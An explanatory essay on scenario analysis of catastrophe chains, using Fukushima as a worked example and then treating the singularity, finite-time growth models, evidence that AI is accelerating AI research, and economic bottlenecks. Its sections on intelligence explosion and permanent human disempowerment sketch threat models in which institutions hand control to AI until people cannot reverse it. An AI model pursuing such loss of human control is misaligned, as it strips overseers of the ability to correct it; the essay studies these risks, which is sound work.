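# Scenario Analysis of Chains of Technological Catastrophe with Singularity-Like Outcomes

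## What chains of technological catastrophe are

A chain of technological catastrophe is a sequence in which one failure, attack or breakthrough makes others more likely or more harmful, so that the final damage far exceeds what the first event could have done alone. Scenario analysis means writing out such chains step by step to see how a bad outcome could happen and where someone could interrupt it. Engineers do this for power plants, and emergency planners for floods and blackouts. More recently, researchers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) have applied the same approach to the whole world. In their scenarios, the endpoint, or final outcome being examined, may be the collapse of civilization, the loss of human control over machines, or runaway technical change. No chain has ever reached such an endpoint, but shorter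 ones have happened. One of the best documented began with the earthquake off the coast of Japan on 11 March 2011.

### The Fukushima accident

At 14:46 that afternoon a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck. Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant were running, and they shut down automatically. A reactor still produces heat after shutdown, and the cooling systems that remove it mostly depend on electricity. The earthquake had knocked out all outside power to the plant, so its emergency diesel generators started. Up to this point, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the plant responded as designed.

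The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake, and the seawall, which had a design limit of 5.5 meters, held it back. Ten minutes later a second wave of 14 to 15 meters went over the top. It flooded the buildings that housed the electrical equipment and wrecked the seawater pumps that cooled most of the generators. Five of the six units lost all alternating current. Batteries should have lasted eight hours, but in Units 1, 2 and 4 the water disabled them or their connections within about 15 minutes, and the operators of Units 1 and 2 could no longer tell how much water covered the fuel. Just before the wave, the Unit 1 operators had followed their procedures and stopped a cooling system that was lowering the temperature too quickly, and afterwards they could not restart it. The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted, hydrogen explosions damaged three reactor buildings, and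 more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

The Fukushima Daiichi accident can illustrate most of the terms needed here. An *initiating event* is the first failure, attack, discovery or shock in a chain. The IAEA applies the term to the earthquake together with the loss of outside power, though an analyst of flood defenses could start with the tsunami. A *link* is a statement of how one event makes another more likely or more harmful. For example, losing power stops the pumps, which causes the fuel to heat up. "Earthquakes cause meltdowns" would be a poor link because it omits the mechanism. The same earthquake and tsunami affected four other nuclear plants along the coast, and every operating reactor at those plants shut down safely.

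*Cascading risk* is harm that spreads because one event triggers the next, as when the loss of power at Fukushima led to the loss of cooling and then to melting. *What are Cascading Disasters?* (Alexander and Pescaroli, 2019) traces the halting of car production in European factories to the same disaster. *Compound risk* is harm from several events that overlap, whether or not one caused another, such as an earthquake during a spell of intense cold, the example in the same work. Fukushima was also a compound disaster, because crews had to deal with several failing reactors at once in a region that the tsunami had devastated. The IAEA found that nobody had planned for simultaneous crises in several reactors. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference page, uses "compound risk" more narrowly, for cases where the combined harm exceeds the sum of the separate harms.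 *Understanding Compound, Interconnected, Interacting, and Cascading Risks* (Pescaroli and Alexander, 2018) warns against using these terms loosely. The distinction matters in practice because breaking an early link can stop a cascade, while removing one event from a compound disaster leaves the others in place.

A *common cause* is a condition that raises the probability of several steps at once. Nuclear engineers rely on "defense in depth", a series of protective layers, each of which should work if the one before it fails. The reasoning is sound as long as the layers fail independently. If each of the plant's thirteen emergency generators had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing on a given day (an invented figure), the chance of losing at least twelve of them would be 13 × 0.9 × 0.1¹² + 0.1¹³, or about 1 in 85 billion. A single wave put at least twelve out of service within minutes.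 Two of the air-cooled generators seem to have survived the flood undamaged, but they could not be used because their switchgear was in a basement that filled with water.

The failures also had a common cause older than the flood. Operators, regulators and the government all assumed that Japanese plants were too safe for an accident on this scale, which weakened plant design, operator training and emergency planning.

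The chain also broke in places, and the reactors at Units 5 and 6 did not melt down. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 stood on higher ground and kept running. Nearly a decade earlier, the plant had installed cables that let Units 5 and 6 share power, and workers used them to bring electricity to Unit 5 about sixteen and a half hours after the blackout.

Disaster researchers usually divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability before they draw any chain. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, damage or disruption. Exposure is the presence of people, buildings and other assets where a hazard can reach them. Vulnerability is whatever makes them susceptible to harm when the hazard reaches them. At Fukushima, the tsunami was the hazard, the location of six reactors on the shore was the exposure, and the low seawall and basement switchgear were vulnerabilities.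 People could choose where and how to build the plant, but they could not control the tsunami.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes what could follow from certain assumptions, while a forecast states what will probably happen. A forecast looks less reliable if the predicted event does not occur by the stated date, but this does not count against a scenario. A scenario fails if its steps do not follow from its assumptions or if it omits something that would have changed the result.

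Both a scenario and a forecast existed before the Fukushima accident. The plant's operator had used a 2002 model of offshore earthquakes from a Japanese government research body to calculate, as a trial, roughly how high the water would reach if a certain type of earthquake happened in a certain place. This was a scenario, and its result came close to the flood levels of March 2011. Japanese scientists, meanwhile, did not consider a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Fukushima credible, which was a forecast because it was a judgment about likelihood. The scenario was good enough to act on without knowing the year of the earthquake, but the company was still evaluating the calculation when the wave came and, according to the IAEA, had added no further protection in the meantime.

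### The singularity, and outcomes like it

The most famous chain in this field involves no accident. Stanislaw Ulam recalled that in the 1950s his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, spoke of accelerating technology as approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their known form. The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

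The argument needs a premise that Good did not spell out, which is that each gain in intelligence must produce enough further gain to keep the process going. If design problems get harder faster than the designers get smarter, progress levels off. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but many people have since questioned it, as the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky notes. Good did not see the machine mainly as a threat. He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early, although he thought its value depended on it being docile enough to explain how to control it. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but his argument about what would follow if one were built does not depend on the date.

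Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its current name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." He considered four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He thought human extinction was one possible result. If the event never came, he wrote, computing hardware would stop improving because nobody could automate the complicated work of designing it. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he added that a very abrupt takeoff would be more like a natural disaster than a social change, with as little warning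 as an avalanche.

Vinge (2007) turned from forecasting to scenarios in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He began with a chain of disappointments in which large software projects fail spectacularly, demand for better chips falls, manufacturers slow down, and the research that depended on new computers stagnates. He then sketched three futures: a return to nuclear standoff, a long golden age, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilization repeatedly falls and recovers. He found the wheel much more plausible than the golden age, but admitted that almost nothing is known about such cycles except that the worst could probably kill everyone.

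Vinge kept these collapses apart from the Singularity, which he still called the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome. The study of chains needs a wider term, because the same sequence of events might end in runaway growth or in ruin depending on one or two links. A *singularity-like outcome* is a change, by runaway growth or by collapse, after which earlier trends and institutions no longer guide what follows. It need not involve a mathematical singularity, such as the date at which a growth equation reaches infinity. This definition is closer to von Neumann's remark, which Vinge took to be about ordinary progress and not superhuman minds, than to Vinge's own usage. Fukushima fell well short of a singularity-like outcome, since Japan's institutions survived and the country set up a new nuclear regulator the following year.

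### Where the methods come from

Herman Kahn, an American strategist at the RAND Corporation, made scenarios a policy tool in the 1950s. He wrote out how a nuclear war might start, escalate and end, partly to force officials to think past the first exchange of weapons. His *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) also asked how survivors might rebuild, and Vinge still cited it on that question in 2007. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell, including Pierre Wack, adapted the method to business. They gave managers several different futures instead of a single projected oil price. In one of them, producing countries forced the price up sharply, and the oil shock of 1973 made the practice famous.

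The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, used event trees and fault trees to break possible nuclear accidents into steps, and estimated a probability for each sequence. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, but the approach still spread through the industry. It covers only the sequences that analysts think to include. The IAEA found that the probabilistic assessments for Fukushima had left out internal flooding and had used optimistic assumptions about how operators would perform.

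Disaster research contributed the emphasis on vulnerability. Alexander and Pescaroli describe the older model as a linear one that led from hazard to disaster. In 1983 the geographer Kenneth Hewitt and his colleagues argued that hazards only trigger disasters and that vulnerability is the root cause. Around the same time the sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents". Nathaniel Cooke, in an introduction to risk scholarship for the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes the theory as saying that some major accidents are inevitable in a system where many parts affect one another and disturbances pass between them quickly with no slack. In his summary, an added safety device can also create new ways to fail. Critics find the theory vague and hard to test.

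Research on existential risk added the most extreme outcomes, but at first it stayed closer to the older model. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) write that early work often equated a risk with its hazard, a habit still visible in the field's lists of separate "risks" such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war.

### What a list of hazards misses, and what a list of links cannot prove

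Studying one hazard at a time lets virologists use their expertise on viruses and astronomers theirs on asteroids, but much of the harm may come from conditions that several hazards share. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. If the ladders are tied together, each is much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Inspecting a single ladder would not reveal this risk. Global trade similarly covers a local shortage with goods from elsewhere, but it also gives a large failure more routes along which to spread.

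Some dangers also stay dormant until conditions change, which Arnscheidt and colleagues call latent risk. If countries cooled the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere and then suddenly stopped, temperatures would rise very quickly. A war or pandemic that halted the program would add this warming to its own damage, and researchers studying only war or only the cooling technology would probably overlook the combination. Cooke raises the related problem of attributing a catastrophe to a single cause. He imagines extremists, driven by climate change, inequality and AI-generated misinformation, who release engineered diseases that dysfunctional governments fail to contain, and he asks whether the resulting extinction would really be "from synthetic biology".

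These are good reasons to study interactions, but weak grounds for thinking that a global catastrophe is probable. A link shows the direction of an influence but may not show its strength, so a diagram with forty arrows can describe a world in which all the influences are weak. Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not a complete causal model, and that researchers in this area know neither the full set of possible outcomes nor their likelihoods. Alexander and Pescaroli expect most future disasters to be cascades to some degree. Even if they are right, their prediction concerns the form of disasters, not how many will grow to global size.

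Real cascades often stop. In 2010, ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed 70 percent of Europe's airports for almost a week, stranding eight and a half million passengers and grounding bone marrow needed for transplants, and then flights resumed. Lists of interactions grow easily because almost any two misfortunes have a plausible causal link. The things that stop a disturbance are easier to leave out. They include a spare generator on higher ground and *negative feedback*, a reaction that weakens the process that caused it, such as a regulator tightening its rules after an accident.

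## Defining the outcome, from collapse to runaway growth

Whether a chain has stopped short depends on where the analyst expected it to end. If the endpoint for Fukushima is melted fuel, the analysis can finish soon after the loss of cooling. An analysis that ends with the evacuation must also cover the explosions, the spread of radioactive material and the government's decisions about which towns to empty, and other safeguards become relevant. Possible endpoints are much further apart for global outcomes. A war that ruins most of the world's industry would complete the chain in a study of economic collapse but leave most of it still to be analyzed in a study of extinction.

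Defining the outcome first also guards against the common mistake of showing in detail that a technology could do enormous damage and then calling the result "existential" without further argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that evidence for one step of a chain does not automatically support the rest. The paper concerns AI and gives no probabilities, but its definitions would work for almost any technology.

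### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

*Human extinction* means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. A disaster that killed billions would not count if anyone survived, and the loss of the ability to have children would not count until the last person died. Because people live scattered across the world and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, an extinction argument has to explain what kills the people whom the original disaster did not reach. Sienicki and Sienicki also flag the assumption that no successors carry on whatever was valuable about humanity's future. An analyst who would count such successors as a continuation needs a different definition.

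*Irreversible civilizational collapse* means that humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization, though people may survive. Recovery need not reproduce today's governments or machines. This endpoint is hard to apply because no one can observe permanence. A society that has failed to rebuild for two hundred years might still do so in the next hundred. Classifying a collapse as irreversible therefore requires identifying a mechanism that keeps blocking recovery, because severe or long-lasting damage is not enough.

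*Permanent human disempowerment* means that humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and has no realistic way to regain it. This could happen without a disaster, while people remain numerous and rich. Institutions might hand decisions to automated systems one at a time, each time for a sensible reason, until the bodies that could have reversed the arrangement no longer work. Delegation that people can still reverse does not count. Whether a scenario ends in disempowerment also depends on a value judgment about which kinds of influence matter and whose, so two analysts could agree on every event in it and still classify it differently.

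These endpoints can overlap, and they do not form a ladder from bad to worse. Extinction could arrive without a prior collapse, and disempowerment without either. This affects the arithmetic. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of an existential outcome into a part that passes through a global catastrophe and a part that does not:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without catastrophe)

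Here Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three endpoints once the catastrophe has happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, Q is 95 percent, and the chance of gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe is 1 percent. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.01, or 1.5 percent, and two-thirds of it comes from the branch without a catastrophe, which an analyst who started from a list of catastrophes would have missed.

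Multiplying the separate chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment gives Q only if the three are independent. They probably are not, because the same surviving knowledge and institutions would help avoid all of them.

### Runaway change as an endpoint

Runaway technological change is the only one of these outcomes whose definition mentions no loss. It is singularity-like, but its result could be very good, as Good and Vinge both thought. It can therefore be the endpoint of one analysis and a link in the chain of another. An analyst studying an intelligence explosion can stop once machines are improving themselves faster than people can follow, but one studying permanent disempowerment still has to show why people could not steer the process, slow it down or recover control later.

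The analyst also has to specify which quantity is running away. Population, economic output or the ability of AI systems can accelerate sharply while the others do not, but writers on the singularity often switch between them without saying so. The mathematics of growth provides the strictest definition of a runaway and shows that a small change can make ordinary growth explosive.

### How a growth equation reaches infinity

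Compound growth never reaches infinity. A population growing by 2 percent a year doubles about every 35 years, however large it gets. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, start from a standard equation that limits growth even more, dp/dt = r p (K − p). Here p is the population, r is a constant, and K is the number of people that the land and available technology can support. Growth slows as p approaches K.

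But people raise K themselves by inventing farming, fertilizer and vaccines. If K rises faster than in proportion to p, the ceiling recedes faster than the population climbs toward it. The "− p" soon stops mattering, and the equation becomes

dp/dt = r p^(1+d)

The exponent d measures how strongly population size speeds up growth. The growth rate, (dp/dt)/p, is r p^d. When d is zero, this rate is constant and the population grows like compound interest. When d is positive, even slightly, the rate rises with the population.

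To find out where this leads, divide both sides by p^(1+d) and integrate from the starting population p₀:

p₀^(−d) − p^(−d) = d r t

As p grows without limit, p^(−d) shrinks to zero, so the left side can never exceed p₀^(−d). That is a finite number, which means that p becomes infinite at a finite time T:

T = 1 / (d × g₀)

where g₀ = r p₀^d is the growth rate at the start. If growth begins at 2 percent a year, T is 1/0.02 = 50 years for d = 1, and 100 years for d = 0.5. For d = 0 there is no such date.

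| d | First doubling takes | Each later doubling takes | Size after 25 years | Size after 49 years | Singular date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 years | as long as the last | 1.6 times | 2.7 times | never |
| 0.5 | 29 years | 71% as long as the last | 1.8 times | 3.8 times | year 100 |
| 1 | 25 years | half as long as the last | 2.0 times | 50 times | year 50 |

A quantity can reach infinity by a fixed date if its doubling times shrink fast enough. With d = 1 the doublings take 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into 50 years. The table also shows why it is risky to fit such curves to data. After 25 years the three populations are 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times their starting size. Errors in a historical record could easily hide differences that small, yet the first curve never reaches a singularity, the second reaches one 100 years after the start, and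 the third reaches one after 50.

No real population becomes infinite. Johansen and Sornette treat the singular date as a mathematical idealization that signals a change of regime, much as the equations for liquid water stop applying when it freezes. A *finite-time singularity* is therefore a property of the equation, which must stop describing the world before that date and does not identify the regime that follows.

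### Two ordinary processes can explode together

The argument depends on a strong assumption when it is applied to technology alone. Suppose the stock of technology, A, grows at the rate dA/dt = b A^θ, where b is a constant and θ (theta) measures how much existing knowledge helps to produce new knowledge. A singularity then requires θ greater than 1, so that doubling existing knowledge more than doubles the rate of discovery. If good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, θ is below 1 and the singularity does not happen.

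Research also uses equipment, however, and better technology makes an economy richer and able to buy more of it. Johansen and Sornette take a textbook growth model that includes both effects. With the number of workers held fixed, it reduces to two equations, in which K now stands for capital (machines, buildings and laboratories):

dA/dt = b A^θ K^β

dK/dt = a A^(1−α) K^α

The number β (beta) measures how much capital helps research, α (alpha) measures how much capital contributes to ordinary production, and a is another constant that includes the share of output that people save and invest.

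To see whether the pair can explode, try a solution in which both quantities become infinite at the same date T:

A = A₀ (T − t)^(−m) and K = K₀ (T − t)^(−n)

Differentiating A gives a term in (T − t)^(−m−1), and the right side of the first equation gives a term in (T − t)^(−θm−βn). The two sides can match at every moment only if their powers are equal. The same step for the second equation gives a second condition:

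m + 1 = θm + βn

n + 1 = (1 − α)m + αn

The second condition simplifies to n = m − 1/(1 − α). Putting that into the first gives

m = (1 + β − α) / [(1 − α)(θ + β − 1)]

n = (2 − θ − α) / [(1 − α)(θ + β − 1)]

With α and θ both below 1, the numerators are positive, so both exponents are positive and the explosion is real exactly when θ + β is greater than 1. A value of θ below 1 no longer prevents the explosion.

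If θ = β = 0.6 and α = 1/3, then m = 1.2667/0.1333 = 9.5 and n = 1.0667/0.1333 = 8. Each time the remaining time halves, technology grows about 724-fold (2 to the power 9.5) and capital grows 256-fold. If capital were held constant, growth under the same research equation would slow forever.

This result is sensitive to β. If β falls from 0.6 to 0.4, θ + β is exactly 1 and the model gives ordinary compound growth at best. If β is lower still, growth rates fall over time. No one has measured these exponents well enough to be sure whether their sum exceeds 1 in the real world, and the date of any runaway also depends on the constants and the starting stocks. Two links in a chain can each look harmless when examined separately, as research and investment do here, and still form a loop that runs away.

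In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer modeled a version of the loop in human populations. In his model, which Johansen and Sornette summarize, more people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and income per person stays at subsistence level, which produces growth with d = 1. Kremer checked the model against population estimates going back a million years and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population. The loop depends on extra output supporting extra people, so it stops once families use their higher incomes to live better and have fewer children.

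### Testing the forecast dates

In a 1960 paper in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted an accelerating curve to world population. The curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date they included in the paper's title. That date has passed, and the world population is a little over eight billion.

The curve fit well from 1960 to 1987, so a forecaster checking it in 1987 would have had no hint that it was about to fail. With d = 1, population is inversely proportional to the time left before the singular date. The world had 3 billion people in 1960, with about 67 years left. For 1987, with 40 years left, a curve through the 1960 figure gives 3 × 67/40, or 5 billion, which matches the actual population. For 1999 it gives 7.2 billion, against an actual 6 billion. For 2020 it gives about 29 billion, when the actual figure was just under 8 billion.

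Johansen and Sornette returned to the problem forty years after the original paper with more data, covering population and world output over two thousand years and share prices since 1790. They found faster-than-exponential growth in all three. Fitting a plain power law gave a singular date of 2078 for population, and 2068 and 2067 for two American share indexes. Their best-known estimate, 2052 plus or minus ten years, came from adding a wave to the population curve, with peaks that get closer together as the date approaches. The wave cut the typical error about fourfold, but it also added three parameters to a curve fitted to few data points, many of which came from statistical models of past centuries.

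Johansen and Sornette tested the estimate by trimming the data in various ways. Seven of the eight versions gave similar dates. The exception used data ending in 1970, when, by their figures, population growth peaked at 2.1 percent, so it covered the acceleration but none of the slowdown that followed.

Johansen and Sornette's share price curve gave nearer-term predictions. The Dow Jones index, then at about 11,000, would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. The index actually first closed above 36,000 in late 2021 and above 40,000 in 2024. It ended 2025 at about 48,000, so it would have to more than double in a year to reach 100,000 in 2026. Its growth from 11,000 averaged a little under 6 percent a year over 26 years, while the forecast needed almost 9 percent. Johansen and Sornette had advised readers to take extrapolations close to the singularity with a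 "hand-full of salt".

They also offered an explanation for the slowdown in population growth. Real systems have friction and limited size, which smooth out a singularity before it arrives. For example, in the ideal equations a coin spinning to rest on a table rattles faster and faster without limit, but air drag and contact with the table bring a real coin to an abrupt stop. On this view, the peak in the growth rate in 1970 was an early sign of the transition. It came about 80 years before the predicted date, a gap of only 4 percent of the two thousand years of data.

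The reply is legitimate physics, and it supports the modest claim that the old pattern of growth could not last. But it makes the theory harder to test, because continued acceleration would have supported the theory and the actual slowdown supports it too. The remaining testable prediction is a change of regime around the middle of this century, but the paper does not define the new regime, so no one can score the prediction. Its closing scenarios range from a severe recession with rich communities in fortresses, through a stable economy built on knowledge, to the settlement of other planets and a new acceleration. Because these include both a disaster and a golden age, even a correct date would not establish which outcome to expect.

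The same history can also be described as a series of steps. Johansen and Sornette cite the economist Robin Hanson, who divided the growth of world output into three periods of ordinary exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, each far faster than the one before. Such a series can look like a smooth curve toward infinity, but there is no date at which it becomes infinite.

### AI that speeds up AI research

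Kremer's loop broke because people stopped having more children as they grew richer. AI could close it again, since a company can spend revenue on chips and run more copies of an AI researcher. This is Good's intelligence explosion in economic terms. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses the case in which AI does all the research on AI software while the supply of computing hardware stays fixed. In many models of this case, the outcome depends on r, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is above 1, doubling the research effort more than doubles software efficiency, so the same chips can run more than twice the research effort and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each round yields less than the last and the process dies out. An r above 1 has the same effect as a positive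 d in the population equation.

Estimating r from past progress may overstate it. Some improvements raise efficiency substantially only in very large training runs, and companies have been enlarging their runs. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a much larger run 4 times as efficient. With hardware fixed, researchers would get the smaller gain. Davidson thinks the bias is slight, because companies probably measure progress every few months, between runs of similar size. He asks them to publish the figures that would show whether he is right.

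The best evidence that the loop has started comes from inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. Staff of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. The measure they could discuss publicly was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI ability into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

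*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, which matters because a company that only buys more chips is not in a feedback loop. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasons for attributing the speedup to AI, though they can check the speedup itself on public models.

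If the attribution is right, AI must be helping researchers a great deal. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much. Overall progress comes from both better software and more computing power, so doubling it through software alone means finding software improvements perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments does not speed up, labor has to accelerate by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally put their own speedup at about twelve times.

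Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. Such dates can be derived from the growth equation. On an explosive path, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left, whatever the value of d, so when the rate doubles, half of the remaining time has gone. METR's two periods have midpoints about sixteen months apart, the later one in April 2026. If the index tracks the logarithm of some underlying ability, a speedup of 1.9 puts the singular date in the second half of 2027. A speedup of 2.9 puts it in December 2026, one of 1.4 in 2029, and one of 1.1 in 2039. METR published no such dates, and they depend mostly on the equation rather than the data, since two straight lines, the later one steeper, fit the same two periods equally well and never reach infinity.

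Earlier data favor the straight lines. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, compared how well several curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, including a hyperbola, the shape with a singular date. Three of four measures of AI progress showed a clear acceleration, but the best predictor for those three was a pair of straight trends, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, when few people would have said AI was speeding up its own development.

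In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that now extends to METR's assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) uses this pattern to argue against the compounding explanation. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, and progress in Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI assistance were compounding, a second speedup should have followed on top of the first. Instead, each company seems to have had one, perhaps when it learned to train reasoning models by large-scale reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful answers). This explanation fits the published numbers well and is simpler than METR's, but it cannot refute METR's attribution because METR saw internal evidence that the public did not.

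On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki wants AI companies to share this measure and base safety standards on it. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The post also raised the possibility of an avalanche of basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

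Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The change is less remarkable if the earlier rate was unusually slow, and there are reasons to think it was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and got the gains from two years of ordinary human research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that there was little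 test data.

A backlog and a feedback loop would have produced the same graph so far, but the graphs should soon differ. The line should flatten toward its old slope once a backlog runs out, whereas a compounding loop should make it steeper again without a matching rise in computing power.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which released Anthropic's own curve in reply, notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) found that openly released models with the same loss still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall. In 2026 the mismatch runs the other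 way, with loss breaking sharply from trend while two capability indexes do not, according to METR researchers cited in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll. The researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use long outputs.

AI research is speeding up, and AI is probably part of the reason. For a singularity, however, the growth rate must keep rising *because* AI's ability rises, while computing power follows its earlier trend. So far, the published evidence shows only one clear change of pace at each company.

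### Bottlenecks

Economists have a more general objection, which applies even if AI research does explode. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus asked whether computing could make the whole economy's growth accelerate without limit, as in Kremer's loop. His answer depended on how easily information can replace the other things production needs, such as energy, land, physical labor and time.

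Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is high when plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and low when both are needed, as with cars and roads. The table shows total output as the information input grows and everything else stays fixed, assuming the two kinds of input matter equally at the start.

| Information input | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
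|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| without limit | 2 | without limit | without limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, infinite computing only doubles output. Scarce inputs limit growth, and information becomes so cheap that its share of the economy shrinks. Nordhaus looked for signs of the opposite case, such as accelerating productivity and a rising share of income going to capital, and concluded that a singularity was not near. That conclusion is old, since his data predate the current generation of AI, but his tests are still good and anyone can repeat them with new data.

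The same table applies inside an AI laboratory, with researchers' labor as the abundant input and experiments as the scarce one. Cotra's calculation uses the middle column, where nine times the labor gives three times the progress. In the left column, no amount of labor could more than double progress. If AI has sped up software progress two to three times, the bottleneck in AI research must be looser than the left column assumes. If the figure is nearer the bottom of METR's range, a tight bottleneck remains possible. METR saw no obstacle that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

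Scarce inputs are harder to avoid outside the laboratory. Drug trials take years because patients take years to respond, and a factory needs concrete, permits and a grid connection. These constraints are good reasons to doubt that world output will grow nearly as fast as AI software improves. They are much weaker evidence against the other endpoints, because permanent disempowerment does not require fast economic growth. Institutions could permanently hand over their decisions to AI in an economy still growing by 3 percent a year.

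## Choosing starting events and mapping the links

A list of starting events has to cover slow changes as well as accidents and attacks. For example, an institution that hands its decisions to AI one at a time may never suffer a shock that anyone would call the starting event. The list also has to cover things that have never happened, which groups of experts rarely think of when asked what could go wrong.

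### From 302 hazards to ten

One way around this is to start with a catalogue much longer than the analysis needs and shorten it by a stated rule. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the United Nations, does this, starting with 302 hazards that the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, had defined. The catalogue has 88 biological hazards, 60 related to weather and water, and 53 technological ones, but only eight societal ones.

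Stauffer and colleagues asked specialists from expert groups linked to the UN office which of these hazards could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe, and used 254 responses. They dropped any hazard with fewer than five answers and kept the ten with the highest agreement. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict said it could escalate, so it scored 100 percent. Flash floods scored 49 percent, with 38 people saying they could escalate and 39 saying they could not. The ten selected hazards were volcanic gases and aerosols, deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, harmful algal blooms, nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption, hazards from internet-connected devices, international armed conflict, and the environmental damage that conflict causes.

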